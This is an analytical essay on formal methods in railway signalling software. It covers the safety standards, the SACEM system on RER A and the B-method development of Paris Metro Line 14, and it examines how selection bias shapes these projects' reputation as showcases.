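# Showcase projects and selection bias in the reputation of formal methods in railway signalling

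## Railway signalling software, formal methods and the claim of success

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains from colliding, speeding, or derailing on points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another). Since the late 1970s computers have taken over more and more of this work, and a mistake in their software can kill people. At the end of the 1980s engineers in Paris began to check some of that software with formal methods, which are ways of specifying or checking a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Railways have since become a standard example for people who want to show that mathematical proof of software works outside the laboratory.

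The claim of success usually rests on a handful of projects. Two are in Paris: SACEM, the train protection system on the suburban line RER A, and the driverless Metro Line 14. In another, researchers in Britain checked the data that adapts the Solid State Interlocking, an early computer-based system, to each station. How well these projects support the claim depends on what the engineers proved and on how people came to cite these projects rather than others.

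### Interlocking, train control and their data

*A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) divides safety-critical signalling into two classes. One is interlocking, the equipment that stops a signaller from setting conflicting routes, points and signals together. An interlocking controls a fixed area, such as a station or a junction. When a signaller requests a route, it checks that no other train has a claim on it, moves the points, locks them, and only then lets the signal show "proceed". It releases the track after the train has passed. The first interlockings, from 1843, were mechanical. Relay interlockings followed in 1929 and computer-based ones in 1978.

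The other class is train control, which monitors trains as they move. Trackside equipment works out how far each train may go and sends it that limit, called a movement authority. The on-board computer uses the limit to calculate how fast the train may travel at each moment and still stop in time. Automatic train protection is the safety function that brakes a train before it exceeds its permitted speed or distance. Busy metros usually use communications-based train control (CBTC), which spaces trains by continuously exchanging data between train and trackside. European main lines have their own standard, the European Train Control System (ETCS).

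The two classes pose different mathematical problems. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), a retrospective on 25 years of practice, notes that interlocking software works mostly with true-or-false values, while the part that manages a train's energy works with whole numbers. Researchers have therefore relied on different techniques for each, with considerable overlap.

Suppliers write generic software once and adapt it to each station with configuration data, which describes the site's track, routes and speeds. *Railway Applications* (EN 50716, 2023), the current European standard for railway software, published by the European electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC, defines generic software this way. The generic program may contain a rule such as "show proceed only if every set of points on the route lies correctly". The data for a particular station then specifies that route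 12 runs over points 4 and 7, with 4 set to the left and 7 to the right.

The generic program and the table must both be correct, and proving one correct does not prove the other. If an engineer leaves points 7 out of the table, even a flawless generic program will send a train over them whatever position they are in. Accident investigators have also taken up this concern. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) cites a 2020 recommendation from the French land transport accident bureau to use verification, testing and formal-proof tools when assessing how suppliers validate ETCS data.

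### Specification, theorem proving and model checking

Take a junction where two routes, 1 and 2, cross the same set of points. A formal specification gives each route a variable, r1 and r2, whose value is either "free" or "set", and writes the safety rule as a formula:

not (r1 = set and r2 = set)

The formula must hold at all times. People can disagree about what "available" means in an English sentence like "conflicting routes shall not be available simultaneously", but the formula fixes the meaning. It also covers every scenario, whereas a test checks one scenario against one expected answer. Writing the formula can be useful even before anyone proves anything. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, an account from inside the Paris transport operator, lists exposing ambiguities in requirements among the main benefits of formal modelling. But if the engineer forgot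 a third conflicting route, the formula does not constrain it.

Theorem proving shows by logical rules that a program or model always obeys its specification. Suppose the rule is that routes 1 and 2 must never be set at the same time, and the program sets each route only when the other is free. At the start both are free, so the rule holds. If the rule holds at some moment and the program then sets route 1, route 2 must be free and stays free, so the rule still holds. The same argument covers setting route 2, and releasing a route cannot break the rule. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of operations, however long. Each of these statements is a proof obligation, a logical statement that a person or tool must prove for the development step to count as correct. Testing can show that the program broke no rule in the sequences that were run, but the proof covers every sequence without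 running the program, and the argument extends to a junction with any number of routes. Tools prove many obligations automatically, but a trained person has to work through the difficult ones, which takes labour.

Model checking replaces the argument with an automatic search of all states of a model for a violation of a stated property. The junction has two routes, each either set or not, and one set of points that can lie left or right, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable states. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every operation the model permits until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state with both routes set, it prints the sequence of steps that led there. This resembles testing, except that the search tries every case in the model. Each further yes-or-no item doubles the number of conceivable states, so a hundred of them give about 10^30. Tools have ways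 of avoiding a case-by-case search, but ter Beek and colleagues still list this "state-space explosion" among the well-known problems of the field.

Suppose the program checks r2 except when a release of route 1 and a new request for it arrive in the same processing cycle. A tester finds this fault by thinking of that timing or by luck. A prover fails to complete a proof obligation, and a model checker outputs the sequence of events that exposes the fault, but only if the model represents the timing. Every formal result depends on its model in this way. As ter Beek and colleagues point out, a system can malfunction despite provably correct software if the assumptions about hardware, operators or other programs were wrong. Testing on the real equipment at least includes the equipment itself rather than a model of it.

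### Safety integrity levels and the European standards

How much checking a function needs depends on its safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 (least strict) to 4 (strictest) for how rarely it may fail dangerously. EN 50129, the companion standard for electronic signalling systems, gives each level a range of tolerable dangerous failure rates per function. For SIL 4, the range is from one failure in a billion hours to one in a hundred million.

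Nobody can confirm such failure rates by observing trains in service. A hundred trains, each running twenty hours a day for thirty years, run for a total of about 22 million hours. Even at the highest failure rate SIL 4 allows, the expected number of dangerous failures in that time is about 0.2, so a SIL 4 system would probably have a clean record, and a somewhat worse one quite likely would too. Software adds a further difficulty because it doesn't wear out and its faults are systematic, meaning that they are in the program from the first day and cause failures only under particular circumstances. The software standards therefore grade techniques for each level instead of assigning a failure rate to a program.

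The first of these standards, EN 50128, came into force in 2001 and was revised in 2011. Its tables, and those of the later EN 50716, mark techniques as mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), without recommendation, or not recommended (NR). A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must write down a reason for using something else. The table below shows the hourly bands beside the grades for formal methods. The 2011 grades come from the final draft, as Boulanger reproduced it in *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*.

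| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Formal methods, EN 50128 (2011) | Formal methods as a form of modelling, EN 50716 (2023) | Formal proof of software components, EN 50716 (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | HR | HR | HR |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | HR | HR | HR |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | R | HR | R |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | R | HR | R |

Formal methods were not mandatory under EN 50128, and the table contains no M, although some papers, including one by ter Beek and colleagues, call them "mandatory". For software design at SIL 3 and 4, the 2011 draft offers developers approved combinations of techniques whose last element is either formal methods or another kind of modelling. The approved combinations for software architecture do not include formal methods. Bonvoisin likewise writes that the 2001 edition highly recommended formal methods at SIL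 3 and 4 but did not forbid processes that rest entirely on tests. The lack of a requirement affected tenders in Paris. In the early 2000s only two signalling suppliers used the B method, in which developers write a specification, refine it step by step into code and prove each step. European procurement rules kept the operator from demanding B, so its tenders asked for B or another method of equivalent proving power.

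In EN 50716, the change in the rating of formal methods from R to HR at the two lower levels is closer to a merger of entries than a promotion. The 2011 tables listed formal methods on a separate line under requirements, architecture and design, and also as one of the notations that count as "modelling". CENELEC dropped the separate lines and kept the entry under modelling, beside a dozen other notations. Nine of those others, including data flow diagrams and sequence diagrams, carry the same HR at every level. A developer has to choose at least one notation, so a sequence diagram showing the messages sent between components is enough.

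Formal proof still has its own line in the table on checking software components, where it is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. But the table approves two combinations of techniques, and only one includes formal proof. The other uses static analysis (examining code without running it) instead, and both include testing and measured test coverage. An assessor must accept either combination if the developer applied it correctly. For configuration data, formal proof is also highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, but neither of the approved combinations includes it.

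CENELEC is also cautious about what proof can deliver. According to the introduction to EN 50716, nobody yet knows how to prove that safety software of any real complexity is free of faults, especially faults of specification and design. An annex describes the exhaustive analysis that formal methods make possible as "rarely done in practice today", except for the critical components of safety-critical systems. National bodies have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw standards that conflict with EN 50716, and a draft amendment, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), would clarify the passages on machine learning without changing the technical requirements. The signalling industry could comply with this standard whether every supplier proved its software or none did.

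### The reputation and three different claims

People who work with formal methods describe the railway record much more favourably. ter Beek and colleagues report that railways have traditionally counted as "one of the most fruitful areas of application for formal methods", and call Line 14 the most emblematic use of the B method. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* calls Line 14 the first reference application and reports that "No bugs were detected after the proof was completed". Bonvoisin credits SACEM with "zero unsafe behaviours detected after 26 years of operation" and cites Line 14 as confirmation.

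Those three publications cover only two projects. In the trade press, railwaysignalling.eu's *Formal methods in railway signalling systems* bases its section "The B method: A success story" on the same two, and mistakenly places the Line 14 system on line 1. The error is trivial, but it suggests that people repeat the story without going back to the project. The better-informed accounts come from people with ties to the projects or the method. Bonvoisin's employer paid for the B method's main industrial tool and imposed the method on Line 14's supplier, and one co-author of the 2026 history works for the company that makes the tool. Such people know the projects best but also have the most reason to choose them as examples.

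SACEM and Line 14 are showcase projects, meaning that people cite them repeatedly as proof that a method works. Relying on them risks selection bias, the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases a claim is about. A restaurant that displays its nicest customer letters by the door creates the same problem. Even if all the letters are genuine, a visitor can learn from them that some people have eaten well there, but almost nothing about how often people do.

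How much this damages the railway argument depends on which argument someone is making, and writers often run three of them together.

One claim is that formal proof *can* work on railways, meaning that a team under commercial conditions can prove real safety software and put it into service. A single well-documented project is enough to establish this, even if someone chose the project because it went well. The reader still has to check what the team proved, about which part of the system, and on what assumptions.

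The claim that formal proof *usually* works on railways is a claim about a success rate. Checking it would require counting all the projects that tried proof, including those that gave up halfway, ran over budget or quietly went back to testing. Showcase projects, however many there are, cannot replace that count.

The boldest claim is that formal proof is the reason railways are safe. Supporting it requires a comparison with the many signalling systems that were never formally proved. Interlockings were mechanical or relay-based for more than a century before computers arrived, and suppliers have continued to develop software by testing under EN 50128. Signalling can also usually stop the train when something may be wrong, an option many other systems lack. The effect of preventing failures is also hard to measure. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025)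 argues for formal verification but concedes that when developers find and correct a bug, hardly any measurable consequence remains.

Dangerous faults that proof exposed after tests had missed them are more direct evidence on this last claim than a record of few accidents. Bonvoisin reports such faults on SACEM, and they show that proof added something on that line. They don't show how much of the safety of railways in general is due to proof. RATP itself describes formal proof more modestly than its reputation would suggest, as "one of the pillars" of its safety demonstration.

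## SACEM on the Paris RER A: proof added after the code was written

RER line A crosses Paris from east to west and was the city's most overloaded line in the 1980s. Drivers followed trackside signals that let trains run two and a half minutes apart. RATP, the Paris transport operator, and SNCF, the national railway, wanted to cut this interval, called the headway, to two minutes, which would allow 30 trains an hour instead of 24. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, explains that traditional signalling could not support such close spacing. The two railways therefore ordered a computer system called SACEM, a French abbreviation for an aid to driving, operation and maintenance.

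The fullest account of the project is in Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston's *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), a set of twelve case studies published by the US Naval Research Laboratory. Gerhart and Ralston interviewed engineers from RATP and from GEC Alsthom, the lead supplier, in April 1992. They describe SACEM as mainly an automatic train protection system. Trackside equipment sends each train data about the line ahead, and an onboard computer works out the train's position from a tachometer connected to the wheels. The driver follows signals displayed in the cab and controls the train unless the computer applies the emergency brake.

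SACEM went into service in August 1988 with trains still two and a half minutes apart, and the two-minute headway followed in May 1989. Publications therefore date the opening to either 1988 or 1989, and both are right.

Sources disagree on the size of the software. In the slides for his 2016 talk, Bonvoisin puts it at more than 60,000 lines of code in the programming language Modula-2. Craigen and colleagues give 15,000 lines, of which about 9,000 were safety-critical and verified. Neither explains how they counted. The verified lines would be 60 per cent of the program by the smaller count, but at most 15 per cent by the larger.

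No French railway had given software a safety-critical role before, and Chartier names two worries about doing so: hardware errors and mistakes in the program. To guard against hardware errors, the designers used a coded processor, which attaches a check code to the values it handles. If a fault corrupts a value, the code no longer matches and the system goes to a safe state. This check could not catch mistakes in the program, because a wrong program on working hardware still produces valid codes. SACEM also had no second program whose results could be compared with the first. Teaching slides from the Ecole des Jeunes Chercheurs en Programmation (2010), a French school for young programming researchers, describe the railway approach of the time as a single program validated with formal methods. The engineers validated the coded processor only by testing, so the proofs about the program depended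 on hardware that had not itself been proved correct.

### Hoare assertions

Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom decided to use some kind of formalism. He told the interviewers that it would have been impossible to test such a new system exhaustively. Around 1980 he began reading the literature and came across the assertions of the British computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare. In Hoare's method, an engineer writes down what must be true before a piece of code runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition), then proves that the code always leads from one to the other.

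A simplified example for a train's speed check takes three lines:

```
before:  measured ≥ actual
code:    brake := (measured > limit)
after:   if actual > limit, then brake = true
```

The middle line is the program, which compares the measured speed with the limit and stores the answer, true or false, in "brake". The last line is the safety rule, which is close to an example of a safety property in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994). The proof replaces "brake" in the last line with the expression that the code stores there, which gives "if actual > limit, then measured > limit". The first line guarantees that the measured speed is at least the actual speed, so the measured speed is above the limit whenever the actual speed is, and the rule holds for every possible speed.

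The proof also depends on the first line, the precondition, being true. If the wheels lock and slide, a tachometer can read lower than the train's real speed. The precondition is then false and the proof no longer applies, although the program hasn't changed.

The SACEM engineers wrote the assertions by hand for each procedure, which is a named block of code like the middle line above, but longer. They proved 132 procedures this way, 111 in the on-board software and 21 in the trackside software. GEC Alsthom later built a tool to carry out the substitutions, but the work remained intricate. In a written answer to the survey, Laurent Lugand of GEC Alsthom called the method "very cumbersome" but reported that it was efficient at discovering bugs, including safety-critical ones.

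### A specification written afterwards

The weak point of this procedure is the postcondition. The person who proved the code had not designed it and worked from detailed specifications and the code itself. Suppose the emergency brake, once applied, must stay on until the train has stopped. The one-line program above recalculates "brake" every time it runs, so it releases the brake as soon as the train drops below the limit. An engineer who derives the postcondition from that code will probably not mention stopping, and the proof will succeed even though the program violates the requirement.

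RATP worried that engineers might copy the code into its own validation. By then, the project also had three sets of software proved with Hoare assertions, and nobody knew whether the sets were consistent with one another. Craigen and colleagues report that RATP wanted to "validate the validation".

A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, therefore wrote a formal specification of software that already existed. They specified what the system should do and refined this step by step towards the code. They also worked upwards from the code, ignoring the bodies of the procedures and combining the existing Hoare assertions into statements about larger operations. Where the two efforts met, they compared the postconditions derived from the specification with those used in the first proof. In the brake example, the specification would include "until the train has stopped" and the old assertion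 would not, so the team would have a difference to investigate.

Accounts differ on how independent the new specification was. Bonvoisin describes it as "retro-modelling the application code", which suggests that the team worked from the program. If so, the specification could have inherited the program's mistakes. According to the survey, the top-down half started from the intended behaviour but followed the structure of the original design. Both checks could have missed a misunderstanding built into that structure. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for GEC Alsthom, judged the new postconditions "more adequate and more complete" than the old ones, so the exercise did more than restate them.

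The sources also disagree about which notation was used. In later slides, RATP identifies it as Z, which describes what a system does in the language of set theory, while the supplier's engineers identify it as the B method. The confusion is understandable because the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial initiated Z, later devised B, and took part in the SACEM work himself. The B version is more credible because Fernando Mejia, GEC Alsthom's formal methods manager, attended the 1992 interviews and co-wrote the 1994 paper, and B is named in both. But the team used B before its tools existed, and could not use it to develop code, as Abrial intended, because the code was already written.

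### What came first

In RATP's account of the project, Bonvoisin writes that tests on the line revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation stage had ended. Software experts then tried formal proof, without any tool, and removed safety faults that the test campaigns had missed. He concludes that proof has a "potential superiority" over testing.

The supplier's engineers remembered a different order of events. Lugand answered that they used Hoare's method "at first" because they knew of no other in 1982, when the project started in earnest. Dehbonei and Mejia likewise write that the validation phase consisted of Hoare proofs and that the certification authorities then asked for an extra check of the postconditions. By their account, proof was part of the validation from the start, alongside testing and simulation, and the second specification came at the end.

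The supplier's version deserves more weight on the order of events because it comes from people who did the work and spoke about it within a few years, whereas Bonvoisin wrote almost three decades later. He may still be right that something alarming happened in the on-site tests. The supplier had little reason to mention it, and a problem there would explain why RATP spent some 18 months studying a system that its builders had finished in March 1986.

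If the Hoare proofs came before the respecification, then the tests and a formal proof had both missed whatever the respecification revealed. The first proof had shown that the code satisfied its assertions, some of which were wrong or incomplete. This is still a success for formal methods, but it came more from writing an independent specification for comparison than from the proof.

### Ten, fifteen or twenty faults

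The published counts also disagree. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) gives a lower number than Dmitrieva's colleague Bonvoisin gave two years later.

| Account | Method named | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Craigen and colleagues, from interviews in 1992 | Hoare assertions, then B | 15 to 20 "differences" in the respecification |
| Dmitrieva, 2014 | Z and formal proof | 10 unsafe bugs that tests had missed |
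| Bonvoisin, slides of 2016 | Z | about 20 unsafe scenarios, corrected before service in 1989 |

The first and last rows probably describe the same discoveries, since the numbers match and both refer to the late respecification. But a difference between two specifications isn't necessarily a dangerous fault. The old assertion may be wrong while the code is correct, or the mistake may affect only punctuality. The figures could be reconciled if the team found 15 to 20 differences, ten of them dangerous, and the 2016 slides called them all "unsafe". Nothing published confirms this. The formal work seems to have exposed several dangerous faults, but the exact number is uncertain.

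Testing also uncovered many anomalies in the specification, mainly in how the system should behave when part of it had failed. RATP's team found them by devising 600 operating scenarios and turning these into a model of states and transitions. Simulation also had to cover timing, because B could not express real-time constraints. The proof extended only up to the main functions, not to the system's highest-level requirements.

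### Effort

Craigen and colleagues divide the effort that went into validating the software as follows:

| Activity | Share of validation effort |
| --- | --- |
| Formal proof | 32.4% |
| Functional testing | 25.9% |
| Respecification | 21.6% |
| Module testing | 20.1% |

The two formal activities together make up 54 per cent. Elsewhere the survey puts the formal work at 120,000 hours, or nearly 70 person-years at 1,750 working hours a year. That is about 13 hours for each of the 9,000 verified lines of code.

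GEC Alsthom believed that the formal work had not made the project more expensive, although it had no figures. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the formal work took more than a third of the project's 315,000 hours, prototype included, and Lugand answered that it had saved nothing on testing. The belief makes sense only if the formal work is compared with another way of convincing RATP that the software was safe. Perhaps any other way would have cost as much, but nobody tried one.

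### The railway line that SACEM saved

Gerhart, Craigen and Ralston (1994), in *Case study*, an article on SACEM in the magazine *IEEE Software*, state that the system eliminated the need for another railway line and so saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Lugand had made the same connection in his written answer, saying that the existing track could carry 25 per cent more trains, so no new track was needed.

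The longer survey by the same three researchers is less consistent. Its opening summary repeats the claim, but its history of the project describes a third connecting line and a shorter headway as two parts of one plan to relieve congestion. Its evaluation mentions only the cost of creating a new line "at an earlier time", which implies that the line was postponed. That fits the later history better. Paris opened Metro Line 14 in 1998, nine years after SACEM reached full capacity, and the line's project name, Météor, is short for a fast east–west metro. Postponing a large investment for some years is worth a lot of money, but less than avoiding it altogether.

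Whatever its size, the saving from SACEM came from running trains closer together. Formal proof contributed only by helping to persuade RATP to approve the system, and the developers also used simulation, fault analysis and tests for that purpose. Crediting the saving to proof would require showing that RATP would have refused SACEM without it.

### The verdict then and the reputation since

The people closest to the work were restrained about it. According to the survey, RATP was rather sceptical of the formal process at first but found that formality helped keep the specification coherent. It valued combining formal methods with prototyping, simulation and testing. Lugand's main lesson was that using refinement during development instead of afterwards might be more efficient. GEC Alsthom then did this on its next systems, and Matra Transport did it on Line 14.

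Outsiders were more enthusiastic from the beginning. Craigen and colleagues called SACEM "perhaps the most advanced industrial application of formal methods" among their twelve cases. The French technical encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur now dates the wide industrial use of formal methods in railways to SACEM. Bonvoisin cites 26 years without a detected unsafe behaviour, but that record belongs to the entire system, including the coded processor, the emergency brake and the drivers, so no one can tell from it how much the proof contributed.

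The faults show that formal methods caught dangerous mistakes that earlier checks had missed. But the comparison with testing was unfair, because the method used last can reveal faults the others missed but can't miss faults they have already removed. If the engineers had proved the software first and tested it second, testing might have looked better. A fair comparison would need the number of faults each technique found and the hours it took. GEC Alsthom had collected such data from the beginning of the project and gave the interviewers digests of it, but asked them to keep the detailed hours confidential. The survey contains no count of faults by technique.

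The company also had a commercial interest in a favourable account. It regarded formal methods as a safety argument for export markets and planned to sell its own tools. Participants reviewed drafts of the case studies before publication. The most detailed source on SACEM therefore depends heavily on people who had reason to be pleased with the project. This does not make the account false, and the engineers were frank about problems such as the cumbersome proofs.

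The team was also unusual. Few software projects can call on the inventor of their method, and fewer have a customer willing to wait while ten people respecify a finished program. Craigen and colleagues thought the respecification may have been a turning point, because if it had failed, the company might have abandoned formal methods or been left with the unwieldy Hoare proofs. On the next project, KVS, a speed control system for SNCF that GEC Alsthom used as a testbed for B, the engineers gave up part of the proof to meet their deadlines.

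## Paris Metro Line 14: software developed by proof from the start

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998 as the Paris Metro's first driverless line. RATP ordered its control system from Matra Transport, a French supplier that later became part of Siemens. Matra's engineers wrote the safety-critical software in B and proved every step of the development, whereas the SACEM engineers had proved a program that already existed. A tool then translated the result into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

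In a 2000 paper, Boulanger and M. Gallardo describe three kinds of controller. One controller supervised the whole line, several section controllers each supervised part of it, and every automatic train carried its own. The section controllers had to prevent collisions. For each automatic train, they calculated a target, a point on the line that the train must not pass, and sent it to the train. Trains with drivers could also use the line, and their drivers could override a signal at stop, so the section controllers had to allow for trains they could not command.

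### The B method, step by step

An engineer who uses B begins with an abstract machine, which describes the data that a piece of software keeps and the operations that may change them. Suppose x is the point up to which a train may travel and y is the rear of the train ahead, both in metres along the track. In simplified notation, the machine could look like this:

```
variables   x, y
invariant   x ≤ y
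operation   extend(d):
            if x + d ≤ y then x := x + d
```

The invariant is a condition that must always hold. Here, the condition is that the train's limit never lies beyond the rear of the train ahead. The operation moves the limit forward by d metres only if there is room.

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for the two conflicting routes. In the form that Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, an outline of the method from 2007, gives it, each operation must preserve the invariant whenever the operation's own condition holds. The tool writes out the proof obligation by putting the new value, x + d, in place of x:

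if x ≤ y and x + d ≤ y, then x + d ≤ y

The conclusion is the same as one of the assumptions, so a prover finishes at once. If there is no room, x does not change, so the invariant still holds. The starting values need a separate proof obligation.

Suppose the engineer forgets d and writes the condition as "if x ≤ y". The obligation becomes "if x ≤ y, then x + d ≤ y". This is false when x is 480, y is 500 and d is 30, since the limit would move to 510, ten metres past the rear of the train ahead. No correct prover can prove it, so the engineer has to find out why the proof fails.

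The train ahead also moves, so the machine needs an operation that replaces y with a newer value m. Its obligation is "if x ≤ y, then x ≤ m", and this fails too, because m could be smaller than y. The attempt at a proof has revealed a case that perhaps nobody had thought about, and the engineer must either make the program check for it or write down the assumption that the train ahead never rolls backwards.

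The next step is refinement, in which the engineer replaces the abstract description with one closer to a program. Say the track consists of blocks 100 metres long and the computer stores n, the number of blocks up to the limit. The engineer links the two descriptions with the equation x = 100 × n and writes the new operation:

if 100 × (n + 1) ≤ y then n := n + 1

The proof obligation is now to show that the new operation does only what the abstract one allows. If x = 100 × n and 100 × (n + 1) ≤ y, then x + 100 ≤ y, so the abstract operation would also have moved the limit by 100 metres. The new limit is the same in both descriptions.

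A real development goes through several such layers. The last is written in B0, a restricted part of B. Mentré (2014) explained in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that B0 contains only basic programming constructs such as conditions, loops, whole numbers and arrays. At this level, developers must also prove, for example, that n + 1 is not too large for the computer to store. A tool then translates B0 directly into Ada. According to Abrial, the engineers on Line 14 did not modify the Ada afterwards.

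### The train in memory and the train on the track

The y in this example is the position of the rear of the train ahead as stored in the computer's memory. Suppose a failed sensor or a wrong position message has left y at 500 when the actual position, z, is 470. The limit x is at 450, and the program checks whether it can extend it by 50. Since 450 + 50 ≤ 500, the program moves the limit to 500, which is 30 metres past the actual rear of the train ahead. The obligation is still true and the proof still valid, because neither contains z.

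An engineer can add z to the model and prove x ≤ z, but only by assuming y ≤ z. A safety margin makes the assumption easier to defend. If the measured position m is never wrong by more than e metres, the program can set y to m − e, and y ≤ z follows. But the value of e has to come from knowledge of the sensors, wheels and track.

On Line 14, information passed through more steps between the track and the program. The section controllers divided the track into "virtual blocks" and recalculated in every processing cycle which blocks a train might occupy. They used electrical detection circuits in the track, optical barriers, position messages from the trains and the results of the previous cycle. Proof could show that a controller combined these inputs as specified, but not that an optical barrier had detected a train.

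### The size and cost of the proof

Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, presented the project to other researchers and reported that it had convinced Matra of the advantages of B for large industrial developments. The figures that people usually quote also appear in Abrial's outline:

| Measure | Line 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 |
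| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Share proved interactively | 8.1% (about 2,250) |
| Effort for the interactive proofs | 7.1 person-months |

In an interactive proof, a person guides the prover. Line 14 used Atelier B, which generates the obligations and first tries to prove them all automatically. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* gives three reasons why an obligation may stay open after that. It may be true but too hard for the prover, it may need a rule that the prover lacks, or the engineer may have made a mistake in the development. Someone has to work out which reason applies. The Line 14 team did this until none of the 27,800 obligations was left open.

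The figure of 7.1 person-months is calculated from Abrial's assumption that one person completes 15 interactive proofs a day and works 21 days a month. At that rate, 2,250 proofs take 150 days. At eight proofs a day, the result would be more than 13 person-months. The figure covers only the time spent guiding the prover. It excludes most of the work of proving a driverless metro, including writing 115,000 lines of B and redoing proofs after a change.

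An earlier version of *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, which Thierry Lecomte published in 2009, gives a better idea of the operator's effort. Lecomte works for CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B. He writes that RATP spent several million euros on turning an in-house tool of the supplier Alstom into Atelier B, and ended up with about as many people checking the development process and its documents as the contractor had engineers producing software.

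### What lay outside the proof

Matra used B only for the safety-critical parts, which Abrial puts at one third of the program. These parts controlled the running and stopping of the trains and the opening of the train doors and platform doors. Ter Beek and colleagues list the safety-critical functions as train location, speed supervision, movement limits, automatic braking and the connections to the interlocking and the platform doors.

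Even in that third, the engineers verified only the properties relevant to safety, as Mentré (2014) points out in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message he had sent a few days earlier. In the example above, a program that never extends x would satisfy the invariant even though the train would never leave the station.

The proof also doesn't cover the translation from B to Ada, so an error in the translation tool would mean that the program on the train is not the one that was proved. According to Mentré, the usual precaution is to have two teams write translators with different technologies and to use one translator to check the other. He considers this adequate because B0 is simple to translate.

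The hardware can also malfunction while running a correct program, so Line 14 used a coded processor, as SACEM had. The computer stores each value multiplied by a constant, plus a fixed remainder that belongs to that variable. Suppose the constant is 97, although real designs use a far larger number. If x has the remainder 11 and d has the remainder 5, then x = 500 becomes 48,511 and d = 20 becomes 1,945. Their sum is 50,456, which is 97 × 520 plus 16. The answer is therefore 520, and the remainder is 16, as expected from adding 11 and 5.

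If a memory fault adds 1,024 to the stored x, the sum leaves a remainder of 70 and the system goes to a safe state. If the processor subtracts instead of adding, the remainder is 6. If it fetches another variable instead of d, the remainder is also wrong, because each variable has its own remainder. A random error would go undetected about once in 97 times here, and far less often with a larger divisor. Engineers can also change the remainders every cycle to detect values left over from earlier cycles.

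The codes expose hardware faults and the proof exposes programming mistakes, but neither helps if the specification is wrong. Lecomte mentions an automatic pilot for a metro, without naming the line, that could not stop a train at a platform because of a specification error. He explains that such errors get in because two or three lines of technical language in the requirements can turn into a full page of mathematics, and specialists have to judge whether the two mean the same thing.

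### Dropping unit tests

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected result. For the extend operation, a tester might try a few values of x, y and d. The proof covers all values, so Matra stopped doing unit tests on the software it developed in B. Accounts differ on whether it also stopped integration tests, which check whether the pieces work together. Boulanger writes that Matra's process reduced all testing to function tests, which exercise an entire piece of equipment, whereas ter Beek and colleagues write that integration tests remained.

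The proofs made it reasonable to drop unit tests as a check for logical mistakes in the proved code. But unit tests also run the translated program, so they can reveal translation mistakes that no proof about the B text could find. Without them, the project relied more on the double translator, the coded processor and the function tests.

### RATP's own checks

RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, independently of the supplier and by different methods, so it did not rely on Matra's proofs alone. The team that Boulanger describes began by reading the specifications critically and listing the properties that each safety function must have. Some properties described situations that must never arise, such as a target overtaking another train. Others described correct behaviour, such as how the computed state of the virtual blocks should match the actual state of the track.

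The equipment was so large that the team then modelled each function separately, using ASA+, a tool for simulating systems as states and transitions. They checked the properties on these models and traced the interfaces between functions to check their connections. They also used the models to choose tests, ran them on the real controllers connected to a simulator of their surroundings, and compared the results with the models' to judge whether they were correct. A fault that arose only when several functions interacted would have been harder to find with separate models.

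RATP produced 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests. This work led to 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions in three applications. RATP had all safety-critical anomalies corrected before the supplier released the latest version.

RATP checked the configuration data separately. Matra had kept the program generic and put the track layout, train characteristics and constants such as cycle times into a shared database. A Matra tool used these data to generate tables for each controller, and the tables had to satisfy the assumptions made in the program's proof. RATP built a tool that reconstructed the original data from the finished tables and compared the reconstruction with the originals. If the generator had put an optical barrier in the wrong block, the reconstructed track would have differed from the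 real one.

Boulanger reports that this reversal alone revealed "a great many errors". A second tool checked the data, case by case, against safety rules written in the language of set theory. It found real problems as well as track layouts that nobody had planned for but that turned out to be acceptable.

### Where "no bugs" comes from

People who mention Line 14 often say that nobody ever found a bug in the proved software, and the wording of this claim has grown stronger over the years.

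| Date | Author | Interest in the project | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1998 | Claude Hennebert of RATP, quoted by CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) | Operator, which paid for the tool | The software was "almost perfect the first time" |
| 2007 | Abrial | Inventor of the method | The global tests that replaced unit tests "were all successful" |
| 2009 | Lecomte | Vendor of the tool | No bug after the proofs in any test or in service; software still in version 1.0 |
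| Undated | Siemens Mobility, in a project sheet | Supplier | Reliability and availability "demonstrated" since 1998 |

Hennebert qualified his claim with "almost" and made it half a year before the line opened. The tool vendor made the claim without that qualifier more than ten years later. Siemens refers to reliability and availability, which concern whether trains run, and credits the record since 1998 to Trainguard MT CBTC, a newer product than the system that opened the line.

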